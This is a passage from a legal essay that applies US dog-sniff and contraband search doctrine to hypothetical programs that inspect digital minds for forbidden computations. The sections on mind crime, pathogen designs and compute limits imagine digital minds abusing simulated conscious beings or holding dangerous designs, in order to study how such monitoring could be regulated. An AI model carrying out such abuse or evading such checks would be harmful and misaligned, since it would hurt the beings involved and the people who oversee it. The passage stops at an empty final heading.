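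In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court avoided the choice. Scalia, again writing for five justices, held that the police had conducted a search by physically intruding on protected property. A porch is part of a home's "curtilage", the area immediately around the house that the law protects as part of the home. Homeowners give visitors implied permission to walk up to the door and knock, but not to bring a trained dog and explore for evidence. That was enough to decide the case, so the majority did not say whether the sniff had also violated Jardines's reasonable expectation of privacy. It did not help the police that the dog could provide only limited information, because they had still trespassed to look for contraband.

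Justice Elena Kagan joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately, with Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, that she would have reached the same result on privacy grounds. She considered a trained drug dog a device that the general public does not use. The police had used the dog to learn details of a home that they could not otherwise have learned without going in, so she thought *Kyllo* already covered the case. Her argument in effect depends on the place searched, because she made no exception for a device that detects only drugs.

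Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with three others, saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in odors that drift from a house to places where the public may lawfully stand. He also denied that a dog is a new "technology" or "device", since people have used dogs' noses in law enforcement for centuries. His first argument closely resembles the one about escaping heat that the Court rejected in *Kyllo*. His second is more persuasive, because Scalia said in *Kyllo* that he wanted to preserve the privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, and dogs could already detect odors then. Kagan answered that even an old or crude tool can fall under *Kyllo* if the public does not generally use it. Either way, Alito's appeal to history would not help the operator of a program that reads minds, because no such program existed when the Amendment was adopted.

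Sacharoff thinks the majority in *Jardines* was protecting privacy without admitting it. Officers who walk up to a porch without a dog conduct no search, so the sniff must be what makes it one, and it can only do so because it reveals something about the inside of the home. The majority could reply that the dog matters because it shows what the officers came to do, and that homeowners invite people to knock but not to investigate. In that case, the ruling rested on the lack of permission, and police who need no permission to be where they are might be free to bring a dog.

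### Apartment doors

Apartment residents usually share the hallway outside their front doors with neighbors, cleaners and delivery drivers. Police can often enter it with the building manager's permission, so they may not need to trespass. That leaves the privacy question that the *Jardines* majority did not answer.

In *United States v. Whitaker* (2016), the Seventh Circuit held that a dog sniff at an apartment door is a search, because a trained dog is a powerful sensory tool that gives police information they could not otherwise get without entering the home. The court drew on Kagan's concurrence and gave privacy in the home more weight than the fact that an alert reveals little.

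The Fourth Circuit came to the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Johnson* (2025). A narcotics task force in Maryland suspected Eric Johnson of supplying heroin and fentanyl from Apartment 201 of a complex with more than 100 units. At about 3 a.m. on August 7, 2019, officers entered the building with the management's permission and led a dog along the second-floor hallway. The dog alerted at the bottom of Johnson's door. A judge issued a search warrant, and police found a mixture of heroin and fentanyl, a handgun and cash. The trial court sentenced Johnson to 150 months in prison.

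The Fourth Circuit regarded the reasoning of *Place* and *Caballes* as "categorical, not context-specific". On that view, it doesn't matter whether the drugs are in a suitcase or a bedroom. The court also found that the area outside the door was not curtilage, because other residents and the cleaning staff regularly used the hallway, the managers routinely let people in on request, and Johnson had no right to keep anybody out.

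Johnson asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues, counted four courts that treat a dog sniff at an apartment door as a search and five that do not. They argued that the Court has repeatedly refused to extend rules about vehicles to homes, and that about a quarter of Americans live in multi-unit buildings. A rule that protects porches but not hallways would give people who can afford detached houses more privacy than their poorer neighbors. Neither the fact-based nor the place-based reading can easily justify that difference, because the dog reveals the same thing in both places. The difference comes from the rule against physical intrusion and from the way buildings are laid out.

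In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's lawyers, Sauer, Duva and Choy, argued that the case was a straightforward application of *Caballes* because Johnson had not disputed that the sniff revealed only illegal drugs. They noted that only three justices had endorsed Kagan's view in *Jardines*, while four had rejected it. They also argued that Johnson had offered no evidence that Cody was comparable to a thermal imager, and that *Kyllo* was different anyway because the imager could detect lawful activity.

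Sauer and colleagues also described the disagreement among the courts as shallow. The high courts of Illinois and Texas had relied on curtilage in cases about small buildings where only a few tenants shared a landing. That left two federal appeals courts supporting Johnson's position on privacy, the Second Circuit in 1985 and the Seventh in *Whitaker*, and both had recently declined to extend those rulings. The government also argued that Johnson would lose even if the sniff was a search. In 2004, Maryland's highest court had approved sniffs at apartment doors, so the officers could rely on that ruling in good faith, and the wiretaps and surveillance gave the judge enough reason to issue the warrant without Cody.

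These last two arguments have no bearing on whether a sniff invades privacy, but they made the case a poor one for deciding that question. Johnson's concession, however, made it an unusually clean test of the two readings, because once everyone accepts that the dog detected only drugs, only its location could make the sniff a search. The Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) gives no reason. The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, but it leaves the Fourth Circuit's decision standing in Maryland and *Whitaker* as the precedent for federal courts in Chicago.

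Two months later, in *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended to phone location records what Scalia had written about homes in *Kyllo*, that "the quality or quantity of information" does not matter. This gives the place-based reading some support, since it suggests that the refusal to weigh the information obtained is not limited to buildings. But the fact-based reading leads to the same result, because location records reveal lawful activities, such as where people worship, work and see their doctors.

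### Dogs that touch cars

The Court declined to review *Fellmy*, the Kentucky case about a dog with her paws on a car, on the same day it declined to hear Johnson's case. In several recent cases, defendants have accepted that a dog may sniff the air around a car but have objected when it touched the car. The Sixth Circuit rejected Fellmy's version of this argument, noting that it would produce arbitrary results, because a taller dog, or Tyra on a stepstool, could have sniffed through the same window without touching the car.

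Idaho's courts are stricter. In *State v. Dorff* (2023), the Idaho Supreme Court held that a dog sniff becomes a search if the dog's contact with the car amounts to "intermeddling", an old term from trespass law. The dog had jumped up and planted its front paws on the driver's door and window. In *State v. Pendleton*, Bevan (2026), writing for the same court, considered a much slighter touch. A dog named Edo had brushed at least one door handle with the tip of his nose during a sniff that lasted about ten seconds. The trial judge thought *Dorff* required him to exclude the drugs that police then found. The state appealed, arguing that the touch was too slight to be intermeddling and that Edo had alerted before it happened. In October, the Idaho Supreme Court reversed the trial judge's order.

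The dog would have revealed the same thing with or without the contact, so these rulings help little in choosing between the fact-based and place-based readings. A Wyoming case, *United States v. Ostertag* (Murphy, 2026), is more helpful because the defendant also challenged the sniff itself. A dog named Becky sniffed Ostertag's car from the roadside and later put her paws on it. The court was willing to assume that the sniff with the paws was a search, but it upheld the officers' conduct because Becky had alerted before she touched the car, which already gave them probable cause.

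Ostertag objected to the earlier, roadside sniff because the dog, Becky, could detect lawful activity, just as the imager in *Kyllo* could. Legal hemp smells the same as marijuana, and he suggested that the scent of methamphetamine or fentanyl might come from prescribed medicine. The Tenth Circuit (2026) answered that people expect less privacy in a car than in a house, and that a sniff reveals only an odor. Officers learn where the odor comes from and why it is there only by taking further steps.

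The answer about odor is hard to reconcile with *Kyllo*. The imager revealed only heat, and the agents had to infer that there were lamps. Scalia rejected the suggestion that the need for an inference kept the scan from being a search, and pointed out that the agents in *Karo* had also inferred from a radio signal that the ether was in the house. If the Tenth Circuit is right about Becky, the reason must be mostly its other answer, that Ostertag was in a car. The result then depends mostly on the place, although the court began by asking which facts a sniff reveals.

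### What each reading needs to know about a mind

To classify a check on a digital mind, someone who holds the fact-based reading must list everything the check could reveal and confirm that each item is something no mind may legitimately run or keep private. The imaginary imager shows how demanding this is. If a forbidden computation and a permitted one share a component, a program that looks for that component is like an imager that detects lamps rather than marijuana. But someone who holds this reading doesn't have to decide what sort of place a mind is. If the report can convey only forbidden facts, the check passes, whether the mind is more like a bedroom or the trunk of a car.

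Under the place-based reading, one has to know whether a mind deserves at least as much protection as a home, and where the mind begins and ends. The length and accuracy of the list don't matter. A mind's current thoughts are presumably inside it. Memories saved on another machine might be too, or they might be more like papers in a rented locker. Even measurements taken from outside could count as a search. An engineer who recorded how much heat the hardware gave off or how much electricity it used, and inferred from that what the mind was doing, would be doing much the same thing as the agents who scanned Kyllo's house from a car across the street.

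Property law may not be able to draw this boundary. The Fourth Circuit gave great weight to the fact that Johnson could not keep others out of the hallway, but he could keep them out of the apartment. A digital mind running on a company's servers might have no right to exclude the company from anything, including the memory that holds its thoughts. Anyone who wants to give it a protected interior would have to define that interior by what the computation does for the mind, not by who owns the machine.

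## Whether a computation can be contraband

When US courts apply the contraband-only rule, they rely on legislatures to decide what is contraband. Police use dogs and chemical tests to find drugs that legislatures have banned, and courts assume that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding those drugs. That assumption is most convincing for things that are illegal for everyone, everywhere. Few things are, and a computation may be harder to ban outright than a drug.

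### Absolute and contextual contraband

Absolute contraband is anything that no private person may ever have. Contextual contraband is illegal only for some people, in some places or for some purposes. Adams gives the example of a handgun, which may be illegal for certain people or in certain places, but someone who keeps one at home or has a permit to carry it may be exercising a constitutional right. A police device that detected handguns on passers-by would flag both lawful and unlawful owners. Prescription painkillers raise the same difficulty, and so do cell phones, which are contraband only if stolen.

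Adams's solution is to define "anticipatory contraband". An item qualifies if police know before they use the device that "there is no lawful right to private possession under the circumstances". Finding out afterwards that the person they scanned had no permit is not enough. Under this definition, police could not scan a busy street for guns, but they might scan people entering a building where no visitor may bring one.

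Even drugs are not always contraband. American hospitals lawfully use cocaine as a local anesthetic, although the Supreme Court in *Caballes* described narcotics as something no individual has any right to possess. The chemical test in *Jacobsen* could not have shown whether the powder came from a hospital's supply. The agent could rule that out only because of the way someone had hidden it. So the Court's own example depended partly on context, and Adams's definition describes it better than the Court's language did.

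### When the law changes

Amendment 64 to Colorado's constitution made it legal for people aged 21 or over to possess up to an ounce of marijuana. In February 2015, an officer in Craig, Colorado, stopped Kevin McKnight's truck because he had not signaled a turn, and a sergeant brought a drug dog named Kilo. Kilo could detect marijuana, methamphetamine, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy, and he gave the same alert for all five. After he alerted at the driver's door, the officers searched the truck and found a pipe with methamphetamine residue.

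Justice Hood (2019) wrote for the Colorado Supreme Court in *People v. McKnight* that the police dog Kilo could now produce "a kind of false positive" even if he smelled accurately. Because the sniff could detect lawful activity, it was a search under the state constitution, and police needed probable cause before using such a dog. The court split four to three, according to The Colorado Sun (2019), and Chief Justice Nathan Coats objected in dissent to a "radical reconstruction" of the state's bill of rights.

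Methamphetamine was still illegal, but the sniff became a search because Kilo was also trained to detect marijuana. McKnight benefited even though the pipe had nothing to do with marijuana. Separate alerts for each drug would not have solved the problem, because a marijuana alert would still have revealed something lawful. Kilo would have had to ignore marijuana altogether. The state argued that marijuana was still contraband because federal law bans it in all circumstances, but the court based its decision on the Colorado constitution, so the same ounce could be contraband under federal law and a private possession under state law.

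Congress made a similar change for hemp, the same plant as marijuana but with less of the compound THC. Since 2018, federal law has treated cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight as legal hemp. Hemp smells like marijuana, and only a laboratory test can distinguish them. In August 2021, a police dog in Kingsport, Tennessee, alerted to Ricco Saine's truck in a motel parking lot. The dog was trained to detect methamphetamine, cocaine, heroin and every form of cannabis. Police found a handgun, which Saine could not legally have because of an earlier felony conviction, and a small amount of what looked like marijuana, though nobody proved that it was. A federal court later sentenced him to 282 months in prison on firearms charges.

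The Sixth Circuit upheld the search in an opinion by Judge Bloomekatz. The court held that officers can have probable cause without ruling out innocent explanations, but it accepted that hemp might one day be so common that an alert would no longer be enough. Pollis (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to hear Saine's case. He argued that if a ban removes the privacy interest, as the Court reasoned in *Jacobsen*, then legalization must restore it. He compared hemp with alcohol, which was contraband during Prohibition, though no officer today would claim probable cause to search a car for alcohol just because it was once illegal.

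Pollis also criticized federal appeals courts for answering this argument with percentages. The Tenth Circuit reasoned in 2022 that an alert still made illegal drugs likely, since four of the five substances the dog could detect were illegal. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit accepted a dog with an 80 percent accuracy rate in the field. Pollis is right that such figures do not show that the sniff reveals only contraband, as the rule requires, though they may well show that police have good reason to open a car after an alert. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 22, 2026, without giving a reason, so the Sixth Circuit's decision stands.

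If banning a thing takes away the privacy of having it, whoever writes the list of banned things controls how much privacy everyone else has. In November 2025, Congress changed the definition of hemp, effective November 12, 2026, to count total THC and exclude some intoxicating products. A product could be legal hemp one day and not the next, though its owner had done nothing and a dog would smell no difference. Some police forces have retrained or replaced their dogs after marijuana legalization, but the operators of a program that inspects minds could edit its list in seconds. They could correct a mistake quickly, but they could also end the privacy of a whole kind of thinking overnight. The legitimacy premise therefore needs some limit on what may go on the list.

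### Possession without knowledge

Sacharoff objects to the premise even for drugs that are illegal for everyone. He points out that the Court's imaginary burglar in *Jacobsen* intends to steal, while a plumber who enters the same summer cabin to turn off the water is not a burglar because he has no such intent. Drug possession is likewise a crime only if the person knows about the drugs, and "Dogs cannot smell mens rea", he writes, using the legal term for the guilty state of mind that most crimes require.

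People often do not know that they have drugs in their possession. Sacharoff cites figures that up to 80 percent of currency carries drug residue, and a guest may leave drugs behind in a bathroom. If residents have no privacy in drugs they don't know about, they will have to frisk their visitors, bring in a dog to check a furnished apartment, or stop inviting people.

A defender of the rule could answer that the drug is contraband whether or not anyone knows about it. Police may take it from an innocent resident, who has no right to get it back. But an alert also leads police to suspect the resident of a crime, and an innocent person has a legitimate interest in avoiding that. The Court moved too quickly from the fact that the drug is illegal to the conclusion that the person who has it is guilty.

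A digital mind might know even less about its own contents than a resident knows about what is in the bathroom. Its developers could have left a process running, another mind could have planted one, or a routine it depends on could be doing something the mind has never examined.

### Films, photographs and invented images

The Constitution limits what a state may ban people from possessing. The Second Amendment protects some guns, and in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court protected some films. Police with a warrant to look for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film in Robert Stanley's bedroom, watched them on his projector and arrested him for possessing obscene material. The Court held that Georgia could not punish him for having such films at home. States could regulate the distribution of obscene films, but they could not base a law on a wish to control a person's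 private thoughts. Georgia argued that obscene films might lead to sexual crimes, but the Court found little evidence of this and thought that states should normally prevent crime through education and by punishing people who break the law. The Court added in a footnote that states could still ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban the possession of child pornography, even at home. Ohio wanted to protect the children in the pictures, whereas Georgia had been worried about the films' effect on Stanley's mind. A ban on possession reduces the market for new abuse and encourages people to destroy records of past abuse, which continue to harm the victims. The Court upheld Ohio's ban but ordered a new trial for Clyde Osborne because of faulty jury instructions.

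Congress later extended the federal ban to images that only appeared to show children, including computer-generated ones. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because making such an image involves no crime against a child. The government argued that the images might encourage people to abuse real children. The Court answered that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough reason to ban speech, and described the right to think as the beginning of freedom. Under these decisions, states may ban the private possession of an image because of the harm to the child it shows, but not because of its possible effect on the viewer's mind.

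None of these cases was about memory. A person who has seen an illegal photograph does not possess it merely by remembering it. A digital mind might remember the photograph by storing an exact copy, which someone else could extract and distribute. The reasons for the ban in *Osborne* would apply to that copy, even though it would also be a memory.

### Freedom of thought

International law allows exceptions to the ordinary right to privacy but not to freedom of thought. McCarthy-Jones (2019) explains in *The Autonomous Mind* that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both treat freedom of thought as an absolute right, which governments may not interfere with even in a public emergency. Following a legal commentary, he divides it into rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to have them manipulated and not to be penalized for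 them. If mental privacy is part of freedom of thought, no list of forbidden thoughts could justify an inspection, and the legitimacy premise is false for anything that counts as a thought.

Courts have rarely applied the absolute right to freedom of thought, so how much it protects is unclear. They have also tended to assume that nobody could violate it. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a court cannot punish what it cannot know, and in 1942 the US Supreme Court thought even the most tyrannical government was powerless to control the inward workings of the mind. A program that can read a mind makes this assumption obsolete, so McCarthy-Jones looks for a justification for the right based on principle.

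The most influential argument against punishing thought uses John Stuart Mill's view that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. If thoughts cannot harm others, society may not punish them. McCarthy-Jones finds this too simple. Thoughts influence behavior, so they can increase the risk of harm, and the law already punishes reckless driving because it increases risk. He argues that thought deserves protection because it is so important to society, even though it is not harmless.

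American courts generally look for some conduct beyond thinking. A convicted sex offender, whom the courts called Doe, drove to a park in Lafayette, Indiana, watched children, had sexual thoughts about them and left without any sexual contact. After someone reported his thoughts to officials, the city banned him from all its parks. A three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit overturned the ban because it punished him for "pure thought". The full court then reheard the case and upheld the ban, reasoning that the city had responded to his actions.

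The case of Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, also depended on the difference between thoughts and actions. In 2012 his wife put spyware on their laptop and discovered that he was chatting with strangers about kidnapping, torturing, killing and eating women he knew, including her. Tunick (2017) describes the evidence in *Brain Privacy and the Case of Cannibal Cop*. Valle had chatted with 24 people, and one FBI agent considered three of them real conspirators. Some messages offered money for a kidnapping on a particular date, and others discussed chloroform and a soundproof basement. Valle also had lunch with a woman he had talked of abducting, though his wife and baby daughter were there too.

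Valle said it was all fantasy. In 2013 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit kidnapping and of searching a federal database without authorization for information about one of the women. The trial judge overturned the conspiracy conviction the next year, ruling that no rational jury could have found that he had a settled intention or genuine agreement to kidnap anyone. In 2015 an appeals court upheld that ruling and reversed the database conviction.

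A fantasy about a kidnapping and a plan for one can contain the same words and images. A program that searched Valle's mind for detailed thoughts of kidnapping would have flagged him, though the courts found no kidnapping conspiracy. To reveal only contraband, the program would have had to distinguish intention from imagination, and the jury and the judge disagreed about which of the two Valle's case involved, even after a full trial.

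Tunick also considers a version of the case in which Valle tells nobody and the police department scans its officers' brains for violent fantasies. He thinks Valle would have a legitimate privacy interest in these thoughts whatever they were about. Their content would matter only when society weighed that interest against public safety. For example, he counts a one percent chance of 1,000 units of harm as ten units on the side of safety. An inspection might then be justifiable, but, contrary to the contraband-only argument, it would still invade a legitimate interest.

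### Conscious minds inside a mind

Mind crime, in which one mind creates conscious beings within itself and abuses them, is the best candidate for a forbidden computation because it has victims. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like child protection services, since someone could create, imprison and mistreat them inside a single computer without anybody noticing. Unlike the photographs in *Osborne*, which recorded abuse that had happened elsewhere, the computation in a mind crime is itself the abuse, so stopping it ends the abuse. The host mind also has a weaker claim to secrecy than Valle had, because the secret also concerns the being inside it, which has an interest in somebody finding out.

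A rule would have to ban the abuse, not just the running of another mind, because that mind might be happy. Bostrom and Shulman would let a contented digital actor play a character who suffers, and they would accept characters that imitate suffering without feeling anything, if that is possible. Such characters resemble the computer-generated images in *Ashcroft*, since nobody gets hurt. Bostrom and Shulman also allow that some limited harm to conscious characters might be acceptable where it would be permissible to treat humans or animals the same way. Some mind crime would therefore be contextual contraband. A rule limited to extreme and prolonged cruelty would come much closer to an absolute ban, because it is hard to think of a lawful purpose for such cruelty.

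The host might not know that it was breaking the rule. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital "method actor" whose internal model of a character suffers while the actor feels no discomfort. The actor could be as unaware of this as the resident whose guest left drugs in the bathroom. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so an inspector might not know either. But the character suffers whether or not the actor knows, which is a good reason to stop the process, though not to punish the actor.

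### A working pathogen design

A design for a dangerous pathogen held in a digital mind harms nobody unless someone builds the organism and releases it. A ban would therefore rest on what the thought might lead to, as Georgia's ban on obscene films did. The justification would be stronger than Georgia's, because the possible harm is enormous and a working design is more useful to a killer than a film is. Unlike a person who only imagines a plague, a digital mind could send a complete design to anyone with a suitable laboratory.

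The design could also have lawful uses, since vaccine researchers may need to know which changes would make a virus more dangerous. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets countries keep biological agents in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. A similar rule for digital minds would make the design contextual contraband, like a handgun. Under Adams's definition, inspectors would have to know before the check that the mind had no permission to do such work. They could look this up in a register of licensed minds, but a check on an unregistered mind could still reveal lawful research if the rule exempted peaceful purposes.

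A mind that set out to make a weapon would know what it was doing, but one working on a vaccine might produce a dangerous design without recognizing it. Whether a design works also depends on how the organism behaves in living cells, so the mind might not be certain until somebody built it. A rule could instead ban a fixed list of known designs, which a mind could compare with its own work, but it would miss anything new.

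### A limit on computing power

A compute limit would cap how much processing a digital mind may use. Exceeding it would be a bit like speeding, which is banned to reduce risk even though it need not hurt anybody. The limit would apply whatever the mind was thinking about, but it would still restrict thinking, so it is hard to reconcile with an absolute right to freedom of thought. Bostrom and Shulman believe this right needs adapting for minds with superhuman abilities, just as campaign finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires.

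None of the processing would be contraband in the way cocaine is. A mind over its computing limit might be doing arithmetic or composing music, which would have been legal earlier in the day or with a bigger allowance. Inspectors would measure a total rather than look for a forbidden item, and they could perhaps do so without reading any thoughts. Even if the mind had no legitimate interest in hiding an illegal total, it could have one in hiding the individual computations that went into it.

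A mind could easily know its own total if its hardware kept count. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies of a mind may have collective rights and responsibilities. Keeping track might be harder for copies that shared a limit, because one could exceed it without knowing how much the others had used.

### When thinking and doing are the same process

Humans usually have to do something with their bodies to commit a crime, if only speak or type. This lets courts draw a line between thinking and acting, even if they disagree about where it lies. A digital mind could imagine a victim, decide to create one and begin the abuse within a single computation, without sending any message or moving anything outside the computer.

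One reason to treat that computation as an act is that it harms another being as it runs, while Mill's principle protects thoughts that do not harm others. Another reason comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would call it thinking inside the head. McCarthy-Jones uses their work to argue that diaries and internet searches can count as thought. The same reasoning can apply in reverse. If torturing a conscious being on a rented server is an act, torturing one on the part of a server that runs the torturer's own mind should be an act too.

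There are reasons to treat the process as thought, too. All human thinking is also a physical process, so if being physical were enough to make something an act, freedom of thought would protect nothing. As McCarthy-Jones notes, people do not choose the first thoughts that come to them, though they can reflect on and reject them. A digital mind might likewise run a forbidden process before it could reject it. It might also need to imagine suffering in some detail to understand why it should not cause any. If imagining suffering vividly enough can create a victim, a strict rule could discourage digital minds from thinking carefully about the harm they might do.

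These objections are persuasive for brief or accidental processes, but much less so for deliberate cruelty that continues after the mind has had time to reflect. One test is whether the harm would be complete even if the mind never communicated with anyone outside again. The victims of a mind crime would still have suffered, but a pathogen design or a few extra hours of arithmetic would have hurt nobody. By that test, mind crime is an act even while it stays inside the mind, whereas computing a pathogen design is closer to preparing for an act, which the mind would commit by sending the design to someone or starting to build the organism.

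A regulator who put all three candidates on one list would have the same problem as the police who used Kilo. A report of "forbidden item present" might mean that a mind was torturing someone, that it was working on a vaccine, or that it had used too much processing to write a piece of music.

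## What false alarms do to the argument

A test for banned items could give false alarms even if everything on the list were absolute contraband. The exclusivity premise requires a sniff to reveal whether drugs are present, and a sniff fails to do that when the dog alerts to a car with no drugs in it. Officers then usually open the car and look through the driver's lawful belongings.

### Souter's evidence

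Justice Souter, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He took most of his evidence from other courts' opinions. In 1997 the Tenth Circuit described one dog with an accuracy rate of 71 percent and another that had alerted wrongly 4 times out of 19 while working for the postal service, and 8 percent of the time over its whole career. In 2001 the Seventh Circuit accepted as reliable a dog that gave false positives between 7 and 38 percent of the time, and an Arkansas court discussed one that had made between 10 and 50 errors.

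Souter's highest figures came from a study that Illinois had cited to show that dogs are generally reliable. Researchers at Auburn University prepared it for the Federal Aviation Administration in 2001. In artificial tests, the dogs gave false positives between 12.5 and 60 percent of the time, depending on how long the search lasted.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Simmons points out that the 71 percent was the share of the dog's alerts that were correct, not a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags. Simmons also considers a bare count of errors nearly meaningless, because a dog that makes 50 mistakes in 100 sniffs is much worse than one that makes 50 in 10,000. But Souter needed only the modest conclusion that a dog that alerts hundreds of times will be wrong dozens of times, and his evidence supports that.

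### Tests of dogs and their handlers

A dog's handler decides whether its behavior counts as an alert. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested whether handlers' expectations affect the result. They sent 18 teams through rooms in a church where nobody had hidden drugs or explosives. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three targets, and that red paper marked a target in two rooms. They also hid sausage and tennis balls to distract the dogs.

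Each team made eight searches, and the handlers reported 225 alerts in total, all of them wrong. In the rooms with red paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. The paper also drew more alerts than the sausage and tennis balls did. UC Davis compares the dogs to Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to count but was responding to tiny movements by the people around him. The experiment does not show whether the handlers cued their dogs or reported alerts that the dogs never gave. Lit, a former dog handler, cautioned that such teams can still perform well.

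In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) ran a follow-up without deceiving anyone. Twenty professional teams each searched two areas that contained a target and one that did not. Eight of the 20 gave a false alert in the empty area, compared with three in each of the other two, though with so few teams the difference could be chance. The researchers told half the handlers the total number of targets, and this made no difference to the number of false alerts.

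The most favorable results come from Rice and Velasco's *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds* (2023). They hid marijuana, cocaine, methamphetamine and heroin in each test room and sent in 34 trained drug dogs. Thirty-two of the dogs found all four drugs, and only two gave any false alerts. But every room contained drugs, so the experiment did not test what a dog does when there is nothing to find, as is the case with most drivers.

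Dogs that find more targets can also give more false alerts. *Explosive detection canines in the field* covers three trials with 56 teams in total. The teams in the trial with the most explosives found also had the highest false alert rates, at 15 percent in realistic scenarios and 13 percent in a certification test.

Some of these problems would not affect a program that inspects digital minds. One handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* contrasted dogs with guns, which fire the same way no matter who holds them. A program is more like the gun, because it wouldn't try to please a handler. But if it misread an innocent process, it would do so in every mind that ran that process.

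### What police find after an alert

Police in New South Wales, Australia, use drug dogs on crowds at music festivals. Members of the state parliament obtained figures showing that officers carried out more than 94,000 searches between 2013 and June 2023 after a dog had detected something, and that nearly 71,000 of those searches found no drugs (InDaily, *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail*, 2023). AAP's *Bad smell for drug-detection dogs at music festivals* gives the same figures and the police's response that the dogs are very effective in the "majority" of searches.

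Strip searches after a dog's indication found drugs more often. Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025) counts 6,716 of them from 2014 to 2023, of which 40.4 percent found drugs. NSW Parliament's *Police Drug Enforcement* (2026) has the newest figures, with drugs found in 217 of 355 such searches in 2024 and 132 of 213 in 2025. Officers still found nothing on almost four people in ten. The higher rate may not mean that the dogs improved, because police were also strip-searching far fewer people after an indication and may have been choosing them more carefully.

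A dog's indication is some evidence that a person has drugs. Only 13.5 percent of all strip searches in the earlier decade found drugs, about a third of the rate after an indication. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the dog was wrong, because the person might have handled drugs recently or hidden them well. The figures also leave out people the dogs sniffed but didn't react to, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from them.

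### How courts judge a dog

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered how to judge a dog's reliability. An officer had stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired license plate, and the officer's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo could detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, the same officer stopped him again, Aldo alerted again, and the officer found nothing of interest.

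Florida's highest court ruled that prosecutors must produce records of a dog's performance in the field, including its false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and Justice Kagan wrote that judges should look at all the circumstances. If a genuine organization has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a judge may presume that its alert provides probable cause, though the defendant may dispute this. Kagan trusted controlled tests more than field records because testers know where the drugs are. In the field, an officer who finds nothing in a car may have overlooked drugs, or the dog may have smelled drugs that somebody had already removed.

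Owsley (2014), in *The Supreme Court Goes to the Dogs*, regards *Harris* as consistent with *Jardines*, the front-porch case from the same term, and finds wisdom in both. *Harris* was about probable cause, which allows for some error, but the exclusivity premise is stricter. A dog can correctly detect the smell of yesterday's drugs, but its alert does not establish whether there are drugs in the car today. A certification test in which every room contained drugs would also provide little evidence about the risk to innocent drivers.

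### What a false alert reveals

The *Caballes* majority replied to Souter that nobody had suggested an erroneous alert "in and of itself" reveals anything legitimately private. When a dog alerts to an innocent driver's car, the officer comes to believe that it contains drugs. Because this belief is false, the officer has not yet learned any private fact about the driver. Opening the trunk is a separate act that needs its own justification.

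In *Canine Sniffs* (2005), Lammers, a criminal defense lawyer, calls this sophistry and argues that a correct alert does not reveal anything in itself either. Both kinds of alert only create a suspicion, which officers then confirm or reject by searching. This goes a little too far, since a good dog's alert makes it much more likely that drugs are present. But the argument does show that the majority treated the two kinds of alert differently. The majority credited the sniff with revealing drugs, even though officers usually confirm this by opening the car. It did not count what officers see when they open a car that has no drugs.

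Souter answered that courts should consider what a sniff is for. Police use dogs to get grounds for a full search, which exposes everything in the car. A thermal imager might reveal private details immediately, while a dog's alert leads officers to them a few minutes later, but Souter thought this delay didn't affect whether there had been a search. He distinguished a sniff from an informant's mistaken tip, which also leads police to search innocent people but which nobody calls a search. A tip comes from an independent person, whereas police gather the information from a sniff themselves. The operators of a program that inspected digital minds would, like the police, be gathering the information themselves.

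Some false alerts reveal private facts even if nobody follows them up. Simmons imagines a drug detector whose only mistake is to react to a certain prescription medicine. Officers who used it often would work out what a false alert meant and learn about people's medical treatment. Similarly, a program that searches for mind crime might make most of its mistakes on minds that are vividly imagining suffering. A false alert would then tell its operators what an innocent mind had probably been thinking about.

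Sacharoff argues that a false alert harms privacy because it is a false accusation. He keeps this argument separate from Souter's, since it would apply even if the police never searched anything. Many states let people sue over false publicity about themselves, under a privacy claim called false light. Slander law treats some false accusations of crime as harmful without proof of loss. Sacharoff uses these laws to show that people have a legitimate interest in what others falsely believe about them, not to claim that a suspect could sue the police over a dog's mistake. He also cites the shame people feel when a library alarm goes off as they leave with nothing stolen.

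This is a good answer to the claim that a false alert is harmless because it reveals nothing private. It is strongest when other people see the alert, as they do at a festival gate or an apartment door. Sacharoff accepts that legitimate police investigations sometimes create false suspicions without violating the Fourth Amendment, and he argues that an alert at a front door is different because it involves the home. If a program flagged a digital mind and another program cleared it a second later without anyone being told, the flag would hardly seem to be an accusation. But if the flag stayed on a record that the mind's employers could read, the mind might lose work because they wrongly suspected it of torture.

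### How accurate a test has to be

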